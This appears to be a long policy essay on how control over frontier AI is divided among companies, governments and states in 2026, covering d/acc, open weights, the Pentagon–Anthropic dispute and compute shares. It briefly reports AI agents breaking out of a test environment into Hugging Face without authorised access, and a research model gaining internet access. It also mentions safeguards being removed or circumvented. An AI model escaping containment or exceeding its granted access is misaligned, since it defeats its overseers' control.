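Even if several labs competed, a few rich companies would still hold most of the power. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, wants to spread it much further. His *d/acc* (2025) proposes "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and choosing ones that don't require a powerful central authority.

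Buterin's argument for putting defence first resembles Jervis's point about the security dilemma. Buterin thinks free societies do well when defence is easy, but when attack is easy they live in constant danger until someone strong offers protection and stays in charge permanently. Spreading AI without improving defences could therefore lead to the concentration of power that supporters of spreading it fear. But relying on a central protector is also risky, because the protector can be the source of the danger. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

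He illustrates the alternative with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. By the time prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise the virus. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough that each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The outbreak disappears within two months without any authority ordering people to stay indoors.

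Critics told Buterin that this would take decades, while superintelligence might arrive in about six years. In response, he first proposes legal liability for the people who use, supply and develop AI. He would also consider making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI hijacks them to cause a catastrophe, which would give many organisations a reason to improve their security.

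If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Buterin prefers this to Aschenbrenner's plan of racing ahead and then imposing limits on China, which Buterin thinks could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization.

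The soft pause is a large concession to central control. If all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop most of the world's advanced AI, and a government that captured one could threaten a shutdown to extract favours. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that danger but make it harder to stop the chips in a real emergency. Buterin treats both liability and the pause as ways to gain time, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

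### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend a similar policy based on a much less dramatic forecast. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, however quickly the models improve.

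They think restricting who may build AI, which they call nonproliferation, would fail and leave society more fragile. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and the cost keeps falling. If a few approved models ran everything, one flaw could affect every user, as computer worms did when most offices used Microsoft Windows. When a model eventually leaked, society would also have invested too little in other defences.

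Narayanan and Kapoor would instead invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so the model can't reliably refuse only the fraudster. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud no matter who or what wrote the message.

Their argument has two limits that matter for relations between states. They leave out military AI, so they do not answer Aschenbrenner's claim about a decisive advantage in war. They also concede that open models and competition, which help if AI is a normal technology, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would promote both cautiously and stay ready to change course.

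Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a badly behaved AI system would fail at minor tasks, and that its owners would shut it down or redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Events in 2026 cast doubt on part of this forecast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, though no one had trusted them with that access. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which is harder to check. In one test, AI models tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often donate willingly.

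The argument about slow economic change has held up better. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with its proponents about safety, accepts it because economic growth has stayed ordinary and American unemployment is below 5%. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that more advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and today's employment figures can't show how fast it would spread.

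In a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan base the case for resilience on the balance between attack and defence rather than on slow adoption, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. For years, automated tools have found software flaws faster than any human, and because anyone could use them, they became mainly tools for defenders.

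Mythos casts doubt on that premise, because Anthropic judged it too good at finding flaws to release to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could give attackers the advantage for a while, as the first internet worms did, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has so far done little to make them more resilient. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their original essay, rejects the essay's forecast but argues that its policies may be right, because attackers will get faster no matter what defenders do.

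### What open weights do to every plan for control

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous user. Anthropic and OpenAI did this to stop a large cyberattack in Mexico in 2026, as Sebastian Mallaby recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. A company that publishes the model's weights loses this ability. Users can then also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*. If a government later bans the model, it has to track down copies on mirrors, torrents and repositories in many countries. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, considers this a problem that European law has not solved.

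Open weights weaken all four kinds of controller, though in different ways.

| Who is meant to hold power | What changes once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| A national government | It can't cut off rivals or foreign users, and it can't easily see what its own citizens do with the model |
| Technology companies | They can't enforce terms of use, and a free alternative limits what they can charge |
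| A world authority | A ceiling on new training does nothing about models already online |
| Many separate holders | They can run and adapt the model without permission, but still need chips and may depend on its maker for a better version |

Open models appeal to governments without a leading lab of their own, since nobody in Washington can switch off a model that runs in their own data centres. Just Security expects most governments, universities and start-ups to build on open models because they can't afford to train their own. It warns that shutting down American open models would push these users towards Chinese ones. But *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that using a Chinese model can replace one dependency with another. A copy on a local server keeps working if relations with Beijing deteriorate, but it does not improve.

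Much of this independence currently depends on decisions in China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights but has so far let them continue. The releases attract investors, engineers and foreign goodwill, and they help companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because it already monitors the internet closely, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. One government could therefore largely end this method of dividing power, which makes it less secure than its supporters would like, although every model already published would remain available.

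Companies on both sides of the argument have commercial interests in it. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter in August that praises open models for increasing competition and giving Americans more control over the technology they use. Microsoft also sells the computing power to run open models. The newsletter Interconnects accuses Anthropic, which sells closed models, of trying to get its Chinese competitors banned. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they do not make either side wrong.

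Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open models could lead to state control. If companies can't charge much for a model that others give away, they may stop paying to train new ones, and governments would have to provide AI as a public service. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Companies can also earn money by running open models for customers, although it is less clear that this would pay for training frontier models.

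### A weapon that a few people could use

Biological weapons are the hardest case for divided power. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, as Kapoor and Narayanan stress. But suppose a future model gave a small group enough help to start a pandemic.

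Dividing power among states works partly by deterrence, which does little against attackers who cannot be identified or do not mind dying. Mallaby accepts that deterrence works between states. He thinks stronger Chinese AI might even make war less likely, since the only country to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. He does not extend this argument to criminals and terrorists, and calls an open-weight nuclear weapon "obviously a very bad idea".

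An attempted attack becomes more likely as more people can use a model. If a million people can use it and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Restricting the model to 10,000 people lowers it to about 1%. Leaving a million people with access but stopping 99% of attempts also gives about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. Only the defences would still work if somebody leaked the weights, but no one has shown that society could stop 99% of attempts with an engineered virus.

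One reply is to restrict only the dangerous capability. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but would hold them to the same duty to reduce risk as closed ones. Özcan and colleagues favour releasing models in stages. A developer could publish an ordinary version and give the version with full biological capabilities only to approved laboratories. This would preserve most of the benefits of openness, but the developer would have to know which abilities are dangerous before publishing, and users might restore what it had removed. Narayanan and Kapoor object that defenders would lose the same abilities. That is a serious problem in software security, where defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it. It seems less serious for a narrow skill such as making a virus more contagious, which few defenders need.

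Another approach is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026, when it gave the model only to partners who would use it to repair software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists 11 organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but no hospital or school. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns against making such restricted access permanent.

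How much a head start achieves depends on how soon an open model catches up. Kapoor and Narayanan put the delay at a few months, whereas the pessimistic scenario from CEPS has an open equivalent of Mythos appearing within 18 months. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* recalls that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 did not come true. But those models were far weaker, so they are a poor guide to the next one. A few months can be enough to repair important software, but not to install air filters in most of the world's buildings or to make every company that sells synthetic DNA check its orders. Work on biological defences therefore has to start well before a dangerous model exists.

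The last reply accepts central control of a small set of models. Mallaby wants the United States and China to agree on limits to open-weight releases, and would let China have somewhat more advanced chips in exchange. Other countries that joined and set up a competent safety institute would get their own switch to cut off dangerous users, so they would not depend on an American one. This fits the fourth position better than a world authority over all AI would, because it does not cover ordinary models and gives several countries their own switches.

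Someone would still have to decide which models to restrict, and would face pressure to add more as small models improved. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want anyone who proposes such restrictions to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. For biology, a reasonable limit would be to restrict only models that testers have shown can substantially help a novice make a pandemic virus. That would leave nearly all of today's open models unrestricted, but the US and Chinese governments would both have to accept the testers' results. Otherwise, a model restricted in one country could be released online from the other.

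## Who decides about frontier AI in practice

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to take charge of frontier AI, while Bremmer doubts that governments still have the means to do so. Several public disputes between the government and the leading companies in 2026 test both views, because one side had to give in.

### Who owns the computers

Companies own most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) sorts large AI computing clusters by owner, counting as public those owned by a government or university. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest was in clusters with both private and public owners, or in private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The real shift may be larger, since companies publish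 less about their clusters than public bodies do.

Governments have kept adding computing power, but companies have added it faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that public computing power has grown by a factor of 1.8 a year and private computing power by a factor of 2.7. Over six years, those rates multiply public capacity by about 34 and private capacity by nearly 390. A government that wanted to catch up would have to expand its own programmes faster than the industry for years, or use its legal powers over machines that companies have already bought.

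By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these five. This concentration gives the five a great deal of power over smaller developers and most foreign governments. But it also makes it easier for the US government to govern AI, because it could reach most of the world's AI computing power through orders to five companies that have to obey American law.

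The gap in spending is just as wide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in data centres, hardware and networking for AI at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. With a GDP of roughly $31 trillion, that is about $430 billion a year, more than a hundred times the $3.3 billion that Segal gives for federal non-defence AI research. The comparison is rough because it sets spending on buildings and chips against spending on research, and it leaves out military and intelligence spending on AI, some of which is secret.

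Companies make most decisions about AI by default because they pay for it. Disputes are better evidence of what happens when a government disagrees with them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The longest dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Judge Rita Lin sets out the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every remaining restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

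Anthropic banned the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. Better technology might one day remove that objection. The company banned the use of Claude for surveillance because legislators had written the law before AI could analyse information about Americans on such a scale, a problem that only new legislation could fix.

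On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that relied on it up to six months. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

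The Pentagon was also thinking about its other suppliers. Axios's *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Anthropic's Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, and a senior official admitted that replacing it would be massively disruptive. But one of Axios's sources acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

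Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, but the undisputed evidence in the California case suggests it had much less power than that. Once the Pentagon has a version of Claude on its systems, Anthropic can't see what officers ask it, change it or shut it down. Anthropic's bans on certain uses existed only in the contract, so an officer who broke them might have caused a lawsuit, but Claude would have kept working. Anthropic's influence came from training, which shapes how each new version behaves, and from its freedom to withhold the next one.

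Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 provision on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
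| Was it retaliation for free speech? | Yes, the government wanted to punish a critic | No, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The label, the ban across federal agencies and the boycott by contractors were all illegal | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Judge Lin thought the government's conduct undermined its claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label, a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close". The four-page memorandum justifying the label also relied on a fear of hidden access to Claude that the government later largely abandoned. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could use the label to punish a company for its views.

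The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a broader view of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the 2018 law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would shape through training. They had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because that ruling applied a narrower definition.

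The majority's reasoning would cover any AI company, since every developer shapes its models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. The effect on other companies could matter more than what happened to Anthropic, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its military business may drop its own restrictions without being asked.

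The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But the court refused in April to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, and judges who reason that way will usually side with the military.

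So far neither side has got what it wanted. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the two bans and now has no Claude at all. Anthropic kept the bans but lost the Pentagon's business, though the California ruling protected much of its other business. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody yet knows whether the government can force a lab to supply a model on terms the lab rejects.

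The government was also divided over Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklist. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Anthropic faced several agencies in 2026, some of which wanted its help, whereas Aschenbrenner and the critics of Bremmer tend to treat the state as a single actor with one purpose.

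### A voluntary test and a compulsory shutdown

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public led the White House to act on frontier models more generally. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework under which companies could let the government test their most capable models early. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

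Under the order, the government's access lasts for up to 30 days before a company gives the model to other "trusted partners", who would themselves have it before the public. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release, but the government might see a model well over a month before most people do. The government would also help the company choose the trusted partners, so a federal agency would have a say in which banks, utilities and software firms could repair their systems first. In 2025, Bremmer warned about this sort of mixing of public and private power.

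The companies got most of what they wanted from this order. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, and Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that technology companies pushed to shorten it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Trump had abandoned that draft in May. Compliance with the final order is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. In October the White House added a second order, on superintelligence, and an accord with the industry, which again relied on the companies' agreement.

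Ten days after Trump signed the June order, his Commerce Department used power it already had to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic disagreed with the government's reasoning but complied.

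The two June measures are legally consistent. The executive order limits only what its own section on frontier models authorises, and leaves intact the powers that Congress has given to departments. These include export law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the export restriction applied to Anthropic's staff. The reliance on export law also explains why the restriction fitted the danger so poorly. If people could get around the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one, but export law gave the department no direct way to stop Americans.

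*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department later lifted its controls on both models. The government had got what it wanted within hours, and the controls lasted almost three weeks. In the dispute over military use, by contrast, Anthropic won an injunction within weeks and is still in court. One reason for the difference is that the main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts export control decisions from most of the judicial review that government agencies ordinarily face. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but from a much weaker position.

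The June restriction is the best evidence from 2026 for Walt and Drezner's view that a determined government can overrule a technology company. It also supports part of the Cairo Review's forecast, since the government moved from asking to see models to deciding who could use them. But it did not give the government any say over what Anthropic trained next, and it worked only because Anthropic kept its weights private and was subject to American law.

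### Buying a share of the companies

A government could also try to gain control by owning part of a lab. Senator Sanders's bill, which has not become law, would put half the stock of the largest AI firms in a public fund. This goes much further than the stakes the Trump administration has taken in other industries.

In August 2025 the administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in government funding, most of which Intel was already due to receive. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. Two months earlier, it had gained more control over US Steel without paying anything. In return for approving the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan, it received a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants.

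If the government held 10% of OpenAI on the same terms as its Intel stake, it would receive a tenth of any dividends but could not stop a training run. A golden share with a veto over training runs and the publication of weights might bring in no money, but it would give the government more power over a lab than any official exercised in 2026. Anyone judging a proposal for public ownership should therefore look at the rights attached to the shares before the percentage.

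A large stake without such rights could even weaken public control. If the Treasury profited whenever a lab's shares rose, officials would have a reason not to order an expensive delay. A golden share would avoid most of that conflict of interest, but a president could use its vetoes to extract favours from the lab.

### What the companies still decide alone

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing a task well. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

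In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough. A model must pass one review before employees can use it and another before release.

These pauses show that a leading lab can stop when it sees a danger, which some accounts of the AI race treat as nearly impossible. But OpenAI chose what would trigger a pause, how long it would last and what would allow training to resume. Its competitors could keep working throughout. A lab can tolerate an 11-day delay under those conditions. If it stopped for a year, it could lose its position to a less careful company, and its directors would have to explain that to investors.

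A longer slowdown, like the one many lab employees had urged on Washington, would need an agreement among labs. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a lab would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

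Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity that no lab's model could go below without permission.

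Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that labs can calculate without arguing over what counts as dangerous. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. For instance, a lab that had reached the limit could spend six months rewarding its model for breaking into computer networks. The model would become much more dangerous, but its perplexity might hardly change.

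Kaplan's objection is strong, because the models that worry governments most are dangerous for what they do, not how well they predict text. Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several. A sudden fall would be a warning to other labs that a competitor's basic model had improved a great deal, even if it were weak evidence of any particular danger.

The proposal also leaves the companies dependent on a government. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so labs that restricted one another's models would want official approval, or at least a promise not to prosecute. American labs also can't bind Chinese ones, which would gain the most from an American slowdown. Somebody also has to decide whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. If the labs judge one another, each may go easy on its competitors in the hope of similar treatment.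 If a public agency does it, the agreement begins to look like a licensing system.

### How Beijing directs private developers

Chinese labs are mostly private too, but the government is involved in many more of their decisions. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The state also holds small ownership stakes that give it disproportionate rights. In 2021, a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Officials can influence training by limiting which chips companies buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

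Companies also influence the governments that regulate them. In July 2026, Chinese regulators were considering tighter export controls on AI models, chip technology and training data. The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an AI-generated summary, names Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu among the companies the regulators consulted. All three have foreign users or hope to win more, so they had good reason to ask for narrow rules.

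The draft that China's commerce ministry published on 16 October is narrower than it first appears. It lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), it would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Meanwhile, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

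For example, a Chinese lab could let a hospital in Brazil use a restricted model over the internet, but the lab would need a licence to install the model on the hospital's own computers. The Commerce Department's June order did nearly the reverse by cutting foreigners off from models running on American companies' servers. The Chinese approach would let labs keep their paying foreign customers, and Beijing could later order a lab to switch off a model that those customers use over the internet.

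The rules on open-source exports may be the most important part. Chinese labs now mostly decide for themselves whether to publish their weights. If a new release involved a listed technology, even a simplified licence would let the ministry delay or refuse it. That would shift significant control from companies to the state, though how much depends on the final list and how often officials refuse licences.

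### Who held which decision

Who controls frontier AI has depended so much on the kind of decision that neither "the state" nor "the companies" is a good answer.

| Decision | United States in 2026 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting, pausing or resuming a training run | The company | The company, though officials influence which chips it can buy |
| Releasing a model to the public | The company, after an optional federal test | The company, after a compulsory assessment if the service could influence opinion |
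| Publishing the weights | The company | The company so far, but the October draft would add licences for listed technology |
| Letting foreigners use a model | The company, until the Commerce Department objects | The company for online use, with state control over deployment abroad |
| Setting terms for military use | The Pentagon chooses its suppliers, and a company can refuse its terms and lose the work | The state, with little room for a company to refuse openly |
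| Owning the lab | Private shareholders | Mostly private shareholders, with small state holdings in some firms |

In both countries, governments have the most power over who may use a model and the least over what a company trains. This is partly because Congress wrote export and purchasing rules long before frontier AI existed, while no federal law requires a licence for a training run. Another reason is that an official can order a company to cut off foreign users without understanding how the model works, but would need expert staff to decide whether a particular training run should go ahead.

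A government order would suggest that control had passed to the state if it forced a lab to start, stop or redirect a frontier training run and stayed in force after the lab challenged it in court. Washington could issue such an order under a new licensing law, or perhaps by using the Defense Production Act to demand a model trained to military specifications. Another order like the one in June would not show that control had passed, because Anthropic obeyed that order and went on choosing what to build, and neither would a public shareholding on Intel's terms. In China, where a lab is unlikely to sue, outsiders would have to look for indirect signs of state control, such as a leading developer suddenly moving its chips and researchers into a state project.

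## How AI power is divided between states, and whether a lead lasts

When the US government orders a company to cut off foreign users, most countries have little to fall back on. Of the AI computing power supplied since 2022, about 72% is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and roughly 18% is in all other countries combined. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* derives these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production.

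Other methods give a similar American share, but estimates of China's range from about 5% to 15%.

| What researchers counted | China's share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips |
| Chips in customs and production records since 2022 | About 10% | Smugglers avoid or falsify the records |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, measured in gigawatts | About 11% | Gives a wasteful chip more weight than an efficient one |
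| Large computing clusters, May 2025 | 15% | Depends on what owners reveal, and is the oldest figure |

The 5% and 11% figures both come from Epoch AI's database of chip owners. They probably differ because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the 11% figure. The cluster figure also comes from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI also points out that chips may be owned in one country and located in another, since companies may build data centres abroad. Neither ownership nor location shows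 who is using the chips, since a Chinese developer can rent American ones in Malaysia.

Researchers usually express computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million chips that are half as fast count as 500,000 H100-equivalents. This measure overstates the usable computing power of chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip's capacity idle.

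China is much further behind in making new chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are so much faster that Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. It has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes that year, its output would reach only about 11%.

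Besides Nvidia, American chip designers include Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips and shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. But the United States leads in designing and buying chips, not in making them. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* estimates that Taiwan made about 90% of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, the United States 3% and China 1%. A war over Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply.

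### Electricity and talent

China has enough electricity to power many more AI chips than it can get. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice the American total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts for its computers. Running at full power all year, they would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours, or 0.015% of what China generates. The site has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

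American developers are short of both chips and electricity. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast they can build, and some also wait years for grid equipment. National electricity totals do not show how much power can reach a particular site, so China's advantage in electricity is probably smaller than the raw figures suggest. That advantage would matter most if China solved its chip problem.

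Talent is divided more evenly. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones, according to Segal. Analysts often measure this by looking up where researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, studied and where they work. The think tank MacroPolo used this method and found that 42% of top-tier researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28% in China. Conference papers have become a poorer guide since then, because the leading labs keep much of their best work secret. If the steep fall in researchers moving to the United States continues, China will keep more of the people it trains.

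### How many months separate the models

Researchers measure how many months Chinese models are behind American ones by finding when an American model first reached a new Chinese model's score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By this measure, Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 using its own set of tests and put it about eight months behind.

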